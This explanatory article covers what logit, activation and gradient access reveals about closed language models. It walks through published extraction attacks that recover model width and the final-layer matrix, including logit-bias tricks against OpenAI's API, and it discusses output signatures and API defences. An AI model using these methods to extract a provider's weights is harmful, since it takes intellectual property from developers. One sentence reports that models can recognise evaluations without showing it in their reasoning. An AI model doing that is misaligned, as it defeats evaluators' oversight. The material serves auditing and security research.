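# What logit, activation and gradient access reveals about a proprietary AI model

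## What are logits, activations and gradients, and how could they give a model away?

The language models behind services such as ChatGPT and Claude are closed. Customers send text and get text back, while the model's parameters (the billions of numbers, also called weights, learned in training) stay on the developer's servers. Outside auditors increasingly ask for access to a model's inner workings. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models for dangerous behaviour, argues that evaluators need this access because models can recognise when they are being tested, sometimes without showing it in their written reasoning. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes an impasse in which evaluators need access to a model's internal computations and providers refuse it for fear of exposing trade secrets.

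Apollo Research, itself an auditor, acknowledges that inspecting training runs would mean handling exceptionally sensitive intellectual property. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared in October 2026 that evaluators' staff could carry proprietary information to rivals, and that both wanted significant control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not claim approval over whole reports. Both companies have since given evaluators access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the access given to the nonprofit METR as employee-like. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)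 reports that many safety researchers find OpenAI's terms far narrower than its chief executive had promised.

An evaluator who works in the developer's office may overhear a training recipe, which a non-disclosure agreement can cover. A separate risk arises if a server returns logits, activations or gradients, because someone may be able to use them to calculate things that the developer never meant to reveal. This claim can be tested by trying the calculation, but that requires some idea of what a model computes between receiving a prompt and producing a word.

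### From prompt to token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of France is" and the model is the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, whose dimensions are public because Meta released its weights.

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 entries. Most providers bill by the token, so customers learn how many tokens their text contains. The model then looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of 4,096 numbers, its embedding. The length of that list is the model's hidden dimension, or width, so anyone who received a single raw embedding could find the width by counting its entries.

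The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that each token carries through the network. LLaMA 7B has 32 blocks, one after another, and every block adds to the stream twice:

x → x + Attention(norm(x)), and then x → x + FFN(norm(x)).

Here "norm" rescales the vector to a standard size. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches an earlier token's key determines how much of the earlier token's value the later token receives. In the example, the vector at "is" can pick up information from "capital" and "France". An interface could show an outsider the queries, keys and values, the table of attention weights between tokens, or the vector that attention adds to the stream.

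The feed-forward network (FFN) works on each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix to get a longer list of numbers, passes these through a nonlinearity, and multiplies by another matrix to return to width 4,096. Some designs use a third matrix. The best-known nonlinearity, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero; LLaMA uses a smoother one. An interface could show the FFN's input vector, the longer list in the middle, and the output vector.

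All of these intermediate values are activations. The residual stream alone, recorded once per block, comes to about 131,000 numbers for every token.

After the last block, the model normalises the stream once more and keeps the vector at the final token. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) calls this vector g(p), where p is the prompt, and writes the whole model as softmax(W · g(p)). W, the output projection matrix, has one row of 4,096 weights for each of the 32,000 vocabulary tokens, about 131 million weights in all, or roughly 2 per cent of the model. Multiplying W by g(p) turns the vector's 4,096 numbers into 32,000 logits, one raw score per token. The attacks on output scores exploit this difference in size.

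Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 5 for "Paris", 3 for "Lyon" and 1 for "the", their probabilities are about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs, are about −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, which are the logits minus about 5.14. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities or the logprobs. Someone who sees every logprob for a prompt therefore knows every logit except for an unknown constant added to all of them.

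Finally, the server draws a token according to the probabilities, most likely "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the procedure. An ordinary customer usually sees only the resulting text. In 2024, several commercial services also returned logprobs for the few most likely tokens, but Carlini and colleagues knew of none that returned complete logits.

### Gradients, and what auditors do with them

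A gradient lists how fast one number changes as each of a set of other numbers, such as the model's weights, changes slightly. The first number is usually a loss, which measures how wrong the model is. For the prompt above, the loss might be minus the logprob of "Paris". If raising a weight by 0.001 raises the loss by 0.002, the gradient's entry for that weight is 2. Developers compute gradients throughout training, which consists of nudging each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

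The "other numbers" can be inputs, activations or weights. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes how auditors can use each.

- **Inputs.** Auditors use gradients with respect to the input to search for prompts that make the model misbehave; since no token lies halfway between two others, the gradient usually concerns the embeddings and only guides the choice of tokens.
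- **Activations.** With gradients of this kind auditors build latent-space attacks, which alter the model's internal vectors directly and can bring out failures that are hard to trigger with text.
- **Weights.** Gradients with respect to the weights drive fine-tuning, or further training, which lets auditors find out whether a few examples revive an ability that the developer tried to remove.

For LLaMA 7B, the input gradient has 4,096 entries per token, while the weight gradient has about 7 billion, one for each parameter. An auditor who fine-tunes the model rarely needs to see the weight gradient, because the server can compute it, update the model and return only the updated model's outputs.

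Users can still estimate gradients that a developer withholds by changing an input slightly and measuring how the output scores change. This is slow, but Casper and colleagues point out that many attacks designed for people without internal access work this way.

### Using a model without holding it

A person who has the weights as a file can run the model forever, alter it or sell it, and has nothing left to extract. An auditor who works through an interface does not have that file. Casper and colleagues propose de facto white-box access, under which auditors can run any internal analysis they like on the developer's servers but cannot copy the parameters. They cite OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 as an early example of running an algorithm this way, since customers could change the model's weights without having a copy of them.

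However, Casper and colleagues warn that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent reconstruction. A small sample of weights probably reveals little, but someone may be able to work out the weights from the products of those weights and their input activations. The developer's objection therefore has to be judged on what the interface returns.

The usual labels for access don't help much here because authors draw the boundaries differently. *Black-box* means outputs only, *grey-box* means some internals, and *white-box* means full use of them. Casper and colleagues reserve fine-tuning for white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box and reserves only custom loss functions for white-box. A contract for "grey-box access"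 could therefore expose quite different things, depending on the definition used.

Charnock and colleagues draw one distinction that matters a great deal for extraction. In their scheme, evaluators with grey-box access can observe activations (read access), and those with white-box access can also change them (write access). Auditors want write access so they can test what causes a model's behavior. They can add a chosen vector to the residual stream, a technique known as steering, and see whether the model behaves differently. Apollo Research mentions evaluations of this kind on Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

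Write access makes extraction easier too. Someone with only read access is limited to the vectors that real prompts produce. If an interface let users set the vector entering a weight matrix and read the output, setting the first entry to 1 and all the others to 0 would return the matrix's first column exactly. Repeating this for each position would return the whole matrix. An auditing interface need not allow that much control. Customers have long had a more limited form of write access through the logit bias, a setting that adds a number to the logits of chosen tokens. OpenAI's version accepted up to 300 tokens per request when Carlini and colleagues studied it.

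### What it means to extract a model

Model extraction is the recovery of a model's parameters, or of a working copy of its behaviour, from access to the model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, opened the field with attacks on services that Amazon and BigML ran. These services trained small models on a customer's data and then answered queries with a predicted class and a confidence value. For a logistic regression with d inputs, the confidence is

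p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β)),

where the weights w and the constant β are the secret. Rearranging gives ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + β. The attacker chose x and can read p, so every query supplies one linear equation, and d + 1 random queries will almost always be enough to solve for all d + 1 unknowns. (The left-hand side is the function from which logits take their name.)

The researchers copied a digit classifier on Amazon's service in 70 seconds with 650 queries, and the copy matched the original on every input tested. Copying a decision tree on BigML required a different method and took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. The services were real, but the researchers had trained the target models themselves in their own accounts. They could still build close copies using only class labels, without confidence values, by extending Lowd and Meek's earlier method for linear classifiers, but this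 took up to 100 times as many queries.

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two aims in copying a model, accuracy and fidelity, that earlier work tended to blur. An accurate copy gets the right answers, while a faithful copy gives the same answers as the original, including its mistakes. If the original mistakes a husky for a wolf, a faithful copy does too. A thief who wants a free product cares about accuracy, but fidelity matters more to an attacker who wants to use the copy to practise attacks on the original or to probe for the original's training data. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) likewise treats extraction both as a threat in itself and as a step towards other threats.

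For a closed language model it helps to keep three goals apart: the exact parameters, a functional copy, and single facts about the model.

For many networks, it is impossible to recover the exact parameters from outputs alone. In a ReLU network, for example, doubling the weights into a hidden unit and halving the weights out of it leaves the output unchanged, as does reordering the units. As Jagielski and colleagues explain, an outsider can at best find one of the many networks that behave identically, which is recovery up to symmetries. This limit does little to protect a developer, because any of those networks would be equally useful to a rival. It also applies only to outputs, since someone who can read the hidden units directly can see their order and scale.

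A **functional copy** behaves like the original model but can have different parameters. The usual way to make one is to train another model on the original's answers. Jagielski and colleagues tried this on an image classifier that its developer had trained on a billion proprietary images, and got accurate copies. Matching a model on every input is much harder. They proved that for some small networks this would take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width, because the network outputs zero everywhere except in a tiny region that the attacker must find by chance. If that region is defined by the values of ten 8-bit pixels, finding it takes about 10^24 queries. The researchers built these networks as worst cases for the proof, and a model trained for ordinary work need not resemble them.

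**Single facts** include the model's width, number of blocks and total size. They cost far less to recover than a copy and are worth less to a rival, but developers do withhold them. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 leaves out the model's size and every other detail of its architecture, citing competition and safety.

Milli and co-authors showed in 2019 that gradients are enough to recover a two-layer ReLU network almost bit for bit. Jagielski and colleagues removed the need for gradient access by estimating the gradients from high-precision outputs, and later researchers extended the approach to deeper ReLU networks. These early methods for exact recovery did not carry over to commercial language models. Carlini and colleagues give five reasons: the models take tokens as inputs, which cannot be changed by tiny amounts; they use nonlinearities other than ReLU; they contain attention, normalisation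 and residual connections; they are orders of magnitude larger; and their interfaces return scores of limited precision.

Two of these obstacles come from the interface rather than the model. An auditor who could set embeddings to any value and read activations at full precision would face only the other three. Carlini and colleagues avoided those three by ignoring the network's inner layers and starting from its last matrix.

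## How do output scores reveal a model's width and its final layer?

Suppose an auditing interface returns the complete list of logits for every prompt. Write h for the last hidden state, z for the list of logits and d for the width. Then

z = Wh,

where W, the output projection matrix, has d columns.

Multiplying W by h gives a weighted sum of W's columns, with the entries of h as the weights. Every list of logits is therefore a mixture of the same d columns, whatever the prompt. For LLaMA 7B, the lists all lie in a subspace, or flat slice, that has 4,096 of the full space's 32,000 dimensions. The auditor can't see W or h, but can measure the subspace's number of dimensions, which equals the width.

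Researchers knew of this limit years before anyone used it to attack a model. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), Yang, Dai and colleagues named it and treated it as a defect. Models at the time had widths in the hundreds and vocabularies of up to about 100,000 tokens. The researchers suspected that the true probabilities of natural language vary in far more than a few hundred directions, in which case such a model could not match those probabilities however much it was trained. They proposed averaging several softmaxes, which removes the limit. Most language models still use a single softmax, so the limit still applies to them.

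### Counting the dimensions

A model with a four-token vocabulary and a width of two is small enough to work through by hand. Let the rows of W be (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each logit is the dot product of one row with the hidden state, so the hidden state (1, 2) gives the logits 1, 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and 1 − 2 = −1. Three prompts might produce the following.

| Prompt | Hidden state (secret) | Logits (visible) |
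|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, −1) |
| B | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 2) |
| C | (2, −1) | (2, −1, 1, 3) |

Someone who sees only the logits can check that C's list is B's minus A's, so prompt C adds no new direction, and neither would any further prompt. A's and B's lists are not multiples of each other, so the three lists contain exactly two independent directions. The number of independent directions is called the rank, and here it equals the width.

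The standard tool for finding such relations among thousands of lists is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It finds a set of perpendicular directions in the data and gives each a singular value, which measures how much the data extend along it. The toy lists have singular values of about 6.71, 3.87 and 0, and the zero means that there is no third direction. Real models compute with rounded numbers, so the surplus singular values are tiny instead of zero. Carlini and colleagues therefore look for the sharpest drop, measured as the largest ratio between one singular value and the next. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, they saw no drop until they had sent more than 2,048 prompts. After that, extra prompts added only tiny singular values.

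An observer therefore needs slightly more prompts than the width, and the prompts can be random. The observer doesn't need logits for the whole vocabulary, because those of any fixed set of tokens larger than the width are nearly always enough. The method assumes that the hidden states span all d dimensions and that no column of W is a linear combination of the others. If either assumption fails, the estimated width is too low.

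Logprobs complicate the count a little because the constant that separates them from the logits differs from prompt to prompt. In the toy case it is about 3.42 for A, 4.44 for B and 3.42 for C. C's logprobs then no longer equal B's minus A's, since every entry is off by 2.40, and the rank rises to 3. Yang and colleagues proved that shifts of this kind can change the rank by at most one. Subtracting each list's average from its entries cancels the unknown constant and brings the toy count back to 2. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, who found the same weakness at about the same time as Carlini's group, handle logprobs this way in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024).

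Full logits also reveal which type of normalisation a model applies to its final hidden state, because the type can change the count by one. One common type, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the hidden state's entries before rescaling them, which removes a dimension. It then usually adds a fixed vector, the bias, which restores the full count. The other common type, RMSNorm, rescales without subtracting anything. An observer can tell the two apart by taking the average list of logits over all prompts and subtracting it from each list. This cancels the bias, so the count falls by one under LayerNorm and stays the same under RMSNorm. Carlini and colleagues confirmed this on GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA. The test also gave the correct result for Gopher-7B, which combines RMSNorm with bias terms and so might have been misidentified as using LayerNorm.

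### From the width to the matrix

The same logits also reveal W, up to a change of coordinates. Placing A's and B's logits side by side as columns gives a matrix with rows (1, 3), (2, 1), (3, 4) and (−1, 2). This matrix is W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix whose columns are the two hidden states. It has the same shape as W and preserves the relations between tokens. As in W, the last two rows are the sum and the difference of the first two. The observer can't recover W's original entries because the hidden states are unknown.

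Carlini and colleagues use the directions from the SVD in place of two raw lists, because this draws on more prompts and loses less to rounding. They obtain

W̃ = WG,

where G is an unknown d × d matrix that can be inverted.

More queries cannot fully determine G. For any invertible matrix S, replacing W with WS and every hidden state h with S⁻¹h leaves the logits unchanged, because WSS⁻¹h = Wh. Leaving normalisation aside, the rest of the network cannot settle which version is right. A transformer's blocks read from the residual stream and write to it through weight matrices, so someone could build S⁻¹ into every matrix that writes to the stream and S into every matrix that reads from it. This gives a second model with different weights and identical outputs on every prompt.

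With normalisation, the trick works only if S preserves the lengths of vectors, so S must be a rotation or reflection. Carlini and colleagues proved that this ambiguity is unavoidable for the common transformer designs, though LayerNorm allows a slightly smaller set of rotations. A general d × d matrix has d² free numbers and a rotation has about half as many, so in principle an observer can remove roughly half of the ambiguity.

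If every normalised hidden state has the same length, the hidden states all lie on a sphere, which the final layer stretches into an ellipsoid. An observer who works out the ellipsoid's exact shape knows the final layer except for a rotation. Carlini and colleagues did this for a Pythia model with 14 million parameters. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the model's width, and they considered the method prohibitive for large production models.

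Carlini and colleagues suggest a possible way to identify G, which they left for future work. Providers often store weights in 4 or 8 bits, so each weight can take only a limited set of values. In principle, only one choice of G would turn W̃ into a matrix made up of allowed values. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving this class of problems, though particular cases may be easier.

### Tests on open models

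To check the method, Carlini and colleagues ran it on six models whose weights are public.

| Model | True width | Recovered width | Error in W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 757 ± 1 | 0.0004 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1,600 | 1,599 ± 1 | 0.0006 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 | 2,047 ± 1 | 0.00003 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 1 | 0.00004 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 ± 2 | 0.00008 |
| LLaMA 65B | 8,192 | 8,192 ± 2 | 0.00005 |

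Five of the six recovered widths are within one of the true value. Developers tend to choose round numbers, often powers of two, so someone who recovers 2,047 will guess 2,048. Finlayson's group recovered the exact width for Pythia models between 512 and 1,024 wide. Storing the weights at lower precision does little to hide the width. When Carlini and colleagues stored LLaMA 7B's weights in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, they recovered the same width with the same number of queries.

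GPT-2 Small is the exception because its final hidden states effectively use only 757 of the model's 768 dimensions. The researchers examined these states directly on 10,000 prompts and found only 757 directions. When they ran the model at higher numerical precision, they found all 768, but the hidden states barely varied along the weakest dozen or so.

The last column gives the typical difference between an entry of the true W and the matching entry of the recovered matrix. Before comparing the two, the researchers aligned them using the best-fitting square matrix, which only someone who already has W can find. The recovered matrix matches W closely for every model, though less closely for the two GPT-2 models. A randomly initialised matrix would be off by about 0.02, which is 250 to 670 times the error for the Pythia and LLaMA models and 30 to 50 times the error for the GPT-2 models.

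These are laboratory results for an observer who sees every logit. But Carlini and colleagues later recovered the widths of commercial OpenAI models through more restricted interfaces, and OpenAI confirmed the numbers.

A rival could use a model's width to guess its total size. Finlayson and colleagues note that most known transformers with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, since unusually narrow or wide models often perform worse. The guess can be far too low for a mixture-of-experts model, which holds many alternative feed-forward networks and uses only a few of them for each token.

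### How much of the model this is

The unknown rotation, like other symmetries, gives a developer little protection. The developer is better protected by the small size of W relative to the whole model. In LLaMA 65B, W has 32,000 rows and 8,192 columns, or about 262 million weights, which is 0.4 per cent of the model's 65 billion. An observer learns even less than this, because the unknown matrix G accounts for about 67 million numbers.

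The final layer, W, makes up roughly 2 per cent of LLaMA 7B, and its share shrinks as models grow. With a fixed vocabulary, doubling the width doubles the size of W but quadruples the size of the matrices inside each block, and larger models usually also have more blocks. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer. They cared more about having shown that someone could extract any precise weights at all from a deployed transformer.

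An observer who has W̃ can solve z = W̃x for x on any prompt. The solution is G⁻¹h, the final hidden state in an unknown but fixed coordinate system. An interface that returns complete logits therefore also reveals one activation vector per token, up to that change of coordinates.

The method does not work on the next component back, the last feed-forward network. It worked on W because W turns d numbers into many more using only multiplication and addition. The feed-forward network ends by multiplying a longer list down to d numbers. Its outputs can fill all d dimensions, so there is no sudden drop in the singular values. Its nonlinearity also breaks the arithmetic of the toy example, in which subtracting one hidden state from another subtracted their logits too. In addition, the observer sees only the sum of all the blocks' contributions to the residual stream, after normalisation has rescaled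 it. Carlini and colleagues saw "no obvious methodology" for going beyond a single layer and attributed this to the nonlinearity, though they invited others to try. The problem is easier for someone who can read activations inside the network.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) analyzes whole continuations instead of the single next token, without considering the model's layers. Each row of its tables stands for a prompt, and each column stands for a possible continuation together with one token that might follow it. The entry is that token's logit, after subtracting the average, when the model reads the prompt and then the continuation. The tables used up to 10,000 prompts and 10,000 continuations, with the 50 most likely next tokens for each continuation.

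For a wide range of open models, a table of much lower rank closely approximated the original. The softmax bottleneck does not explain this, because it concerns only the next token. The pattern is not built into the architecture either, since it was absent at the start of training and emerged early in pre-training.

Golowich and colleagues then used the pattern to generate a reply to a prompt without sending it to the model. They expressed the prompt's row as a weighted sum of rows for unrelated or nonsensical prompts, queried the model with those prompts, and combined the results. With OLMo 1B, a small open model, the replies were coherent and followed the model's own probabilities more closely than strong baselines did, including earlier checkpoints of the same model.

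This matters for extraction because *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) proves that, if a model's tables have exactly low rank, an algorithm can learn the model efficiently by querying its logits, while learning it from sampled text alone is intractable in the worst case. A model has logit rank d if no such table has rank above d, whichever prompts and continuations one chooses. The logits for d suitable prompts then determine the rest, much as A and B determined C. Real models satisfy this condition only approximately, and the algorithm would copy the model's behavior, not its weights. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that logits are harmless because W is small.

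### Signatures

The subspace that reveals the width is also useful to customers and auditors. In the toy model, the third logit is always the sum of the first two and the fourth is always their difference. The list (5, 2, 7, 3) satisfies both rules, but (5, 2, 6, 3) breaks the first, so this model cannot have produced it. A different W would almost certainly produce different rules. In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues proposed using these rules as a signature that lets someone with a full list of output scores identify the model that produced it without knowing the prompt.

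They tested this on checkpoints of Pythia 70M, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. An output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 fitted that checkpoint's subspace, but not those of the checkpoints saved just before and after it or those of the other models in the comparison.

Such a sensitive test could show customers when a provider has changed a model without telling them. If the scores change but the subspace does not, W is probably the same, and the provider has changed a hidden prompt or retrained some earlier part of the network. If the whole subspace changes, the provider has probably retrained the full model. A change in only a few dimensions would suggest LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a low-rank correction to the weights, though Finlayson and colleagues had no efficient algorithm for detecting this. They also suggest checking whether a company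 is reselling an open model whose licence forbids commercial use. A match would be strong evidence, but a company could avoid one by fine-tuning the model slightly.

Finlayson and colleagues concluded that these benefits outweigh the harm to providers. They argue that knowing the width does not let a competitor fully recover W or improve its own model. They accept that their method makes it cheaper to collect full outputs, which people can use to copy a model or reconstruct hidden prompts, but they expect little damage because both threats already existed. Their argument about the width is convincing, but the damage from copying depends on how much full outputs help someone copy a model, which they did not measure.

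A signature made of linear rules is easy to forge, because anyone who has worked out the toy model's rules can invent a list such as (5, 2, 7, 3) that obeys them. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) therefore uses the ellipse as a signature. If the toy model normalised its hidden states to length 1, the squares of the first two logits would have to add up to 1. The invented list fails this test, but (0.6, 0.8, 1.4, −0.2) passes.

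The experiment used Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. The researchers first moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces, in effect forging the linear signature. They then measured how far the outputs lay from each model's ellipse. The outputs were always closest to the ellipse of the model that produced them, by several orders of magnitude. The test also distinguished the final version of Olmo 2 from the checkpoint before it.

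Forging the ellipse is much harder than forging the linear rules because an ellipse in d dimensions has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients. At a width of 4,096, that is 8,394,752 unknowns, and each full list of scores supplies only one equation, whereas about 4,096 lists are enough to find the linear rules. Solving the equations is also slow. With the best method known for fitting ellipses, doubling the width multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues succeeded on a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. Extrapolating from timings at widths of 8 to 256, they estimate that a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they offer the figure only as a guide to intuition. They also estimate that the queries for a model of that size would cost over $16 million. An auditor with free access to complete logits would avoid that cost but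 would still have to solve the equations.

The same computation would remove the half of the ambiguity in W that can be removed, so these estimates also indicate how hard it is to determine a large model's final layer from its outputs alone. They hold only for known methods. Finlayson and colleagues could not rule out a faster one, and they point out that the difficulty grows polynomially with the width, which is much weaker than a cryptographic guarantee.

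They propose that a provider give its ellipse to a trusted third party. If a customer then sued over a harmful output and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check the logprobs without holding the whole model or seeing the prompt. But the check covers one token at a time, so a forger could save genuine outputs and splice them into a text that the model never wrote. A provider could also erase the signature by altering the scores before returning them. The scheme also fails if outsiders can see the final hidden states, since anyone with about d of them and the matching logits could solve z = Wh for W directly.

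## Do these attacks work on commercial APIs, and what have providers changed?

Counting a model's dimensions takes thousands of long lists of logits, which OpenAI's API did not return. In early 2024, it gave logprobs for only the five most likely tokens at each position, but it also accepted a logit bias, which let customers push tokens of their choice into the top five. Carlini's and Finlayson's groups each found that combining these two features was enough to rebuild the full list.

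### Rebuilding the logits

The three-token model from the earlier example has logits of 5 for "Paris", 3 for "Lyon" and 1 for "the". If the API returns only the top two logprobs, it leaves out "the". But if a customer adds 10 to the logit for "the", it becomes the most likely token, and the API returns about −0.003 for "the" and −6.003 for "Paris".

The bias has changed both numbers, because the sum in the softmax has grown. Call the new sum N. Let z stand for the original logits and y for the returned logprobs, with a bias B on token i and none on a reference token R. Then

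y_i = z_i + B − log N

y_R = z_R − log N.

The customer doesn't know N, but subtracting the first line from the second removes it:

z_R − z_i = y_R − y_i + B.

In the example, −6.003 + 0.003 + 10 = 4, which is the true gap between "Paris" and "the". Carlini and colleagues print this formula with −B, which would give −16. The minus sign must be a mistake, and the equivalent formula in Finlayson and colleagues has the correct sign.

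Each reply contains five logprobs, one for the reference token and four for tokens the customer chooses, so each query gives four logits. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a complete list of logits takes 25,000 queries. Finding only the model's width takes fewer queries because it doesn't require complete lists.

In theory a customer could learn five logits per query by doing without the reference token. Both groups worked out how, but found the arithmetic unstable. Finlayson's version multiplies by e^B, about 10^43 at the maximum bias of 100, while the probabilities of the five boosted tokens add up to almost exactly 1, so tiny rounding errors ruin the answer. In Carlini's tests, the five-logit method needed more queries than the four-logit method and gave less precise results.

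The first of two remaining practical problems was price. OpenAI billed by the token, and gpt-3.5-turbo added about seven tokens of overhead to each request. Carlini and colleagues spread this cost over many prompts by giving one token a large bias, so that the model kept repeating it, and four others a slightly smaller bias, so that they stayed in the top five. Each repetition lengthened the text and so counted as a new prompt, and a single request returned four logits for each of these prompts.

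The other problem was that OpenAI's API did not always give the same answer to the same request. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that several copies of the model ran on different hardware and produced slightly different numbers. To avoid mixing results from different copies, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased. The gap between those two logprobs does not depend on the bias, so it shows which copy answered. This uses another of the five places and requires enough queries to complete the list for at least one copy. With four copies, they estimate about 133,000 queries per list instead of 25,000.

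### Recovery without logprobs

An API that returns only text can still reveal logits if it accepts a logit bias. Suppose the server always picks the highest-scoring token. In the example, it picks "Paris" until the bias on "the" exceeds 4. The bias at which the output changes equals the gap between the two logits.

A customer can find that point by trying a bias halfway along the possible range, seeing which token the model returns, and repeating the process on the half that must contain the point. If the gap is between 0 and 100, ten queries narrow it to about 0.1. Biasing many tokens at once is faster. If the model returns "Lyon", its biased score must be higher than every other token's, so one reply puts a limit on many gaps.

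Carlini and colleagues measured how many queries each method needed and how closely the recovered logits agreed with the true ones.

| What the API allows | Method | Queries per logit | Bits of precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs, free choice of bias | Compare four tokens with a reference | 0.25 | 23.0 |
| Top logprob only, bias of 0 or −1 | Watch the top token's probability change | 1.0 | 6.1 |
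| No logprobs, free choice of bias | Halve the range, one token at a time | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| No logprobs, free choice of bias | Bias many tokens at once (best version) | 3.7 | 18.0 |

The best method without logprobs takes 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many as the method with them. The researchers calculated that no method without logprobs could cut that number by more than half.

The second row shows that an attack can work with very little information from the interface. A bias of −1 can't make a rare token appear in the output, but it moves a little of that token's probability to the other tokens. In the example, lowering the logit of "the" by 1 raises the probability of "Paris" from 0.867 to 0.876, and an attacker can calculate the probability of "the" from that increase. The increase is very small for a rare token, which is why this method is so imprecise.

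### Results on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues attacked five OpenAI models that were available on 1 January 2024. They chose these five because these were the only production models they had advance permission to attack.

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
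| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were exactly right. Carlini's group extracted the output projection matrices of only ada and babbage. One passage in their paper says that both attacks worked on all five models, but the results table lists the other three matrices as not extracted, to protect the weights. The group compared the two extracted matrices with the real ones and found a close match, up to the unknown change of coordinates. The saved logprobs also showed that both models use LayerNorm.

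The attacks cost little but took many queries. Finding ada's width took up to 2 million queries, and recovering its whole matrix took up to 20 million. For the two gpt-3.5 models, finding the width alone took up to 40 million.

Before publishing, the researchers told every service they knew was vulnerable, and several others that might be vulnerable to a variant of the attack. They deleted the data they had extracted. They published the widths of the first three models because OpenAI had retired or was retiring them. They withheld the other two widths at the request of OpenAI, which apparently wanted to keep the widths of its current models private.

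An estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width was still publicly available. In February 2024, Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 lists of output scores from a slightly later version, 0125, for under $1,000. The singular values dropped somewhere between the 4,600th and the 4,650th, which would put the width in that range. They thought the true width was probably 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and corrupted lists can only increase the estimate. About 500 corrupted lists would explain the difference.

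That is a reasonable guess but not a measurement. OpenAI's own babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two, and 4,608 (36 × 128) falls inside the range that Finlayson's group measured. Carlini's group had confirmed widths for two related models but did not publish them, so the only published estimate is unconfirmed.

### Defences and what they cost customers

OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 was also vulnerable, both changed their APIs after Carlini's group contacted them. Carlini and colleagues say the changes prevent the attack or make it more expensive, but they don't describe them in detail. The two groups' papers discuss a wider set of options, most of which would make the APIs less useful to ordinary customers.

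**Removing the logit bias** is the simplest defense. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no way to recover full outputs without the bias. But customers use it to restrict a model to a fixed set of answers, block unwanted words and imitate the effects of fine-tuning. Carlini's group suggests offering a list of banned tokens instead, which would keep some of these uses. The list would have to be short if the API also returned logprobs. Otherwise a customer could ban the five most likely tokens, read the next five, and repeat this until they had covered the vocabulary.

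A provider could forbid customers from using logit bias and logprobs in the same request, while leaving each available on its own. OpenAI imposed a similar restriction in 2023, when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with "echo", a setting that returned scores for the prompt as well as the reply. An attacker could still use the bias alone, at roughly ten times the cost by Carlini's estimate. Finlayson and colleagues believed that OpenAI was relying on this extra cost, and they doubted that it would last. Once an attacker has found the subspace that contains a model's outputs, the number of scores needed to work out a complete list is about equal to the model's width. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, that cuts the work per list by a factor of about 24. Finding the subspace is expensive, but it only has to be done once, and whoever does it can publish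 the result.

**Adding enough noise** to the logits would stop the attack, but it can make the model less useful. Providers could limit the damage by rounding or perturbing the returned logprobs while leaving the text unchanged, as *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) suggests. Only people who use logprobs would then be affected, such as those who use them to judge how confident a model is in its answer. Fresh noise on every reply is also fairly weak protection, since an attacker can repeat a query and average the results.

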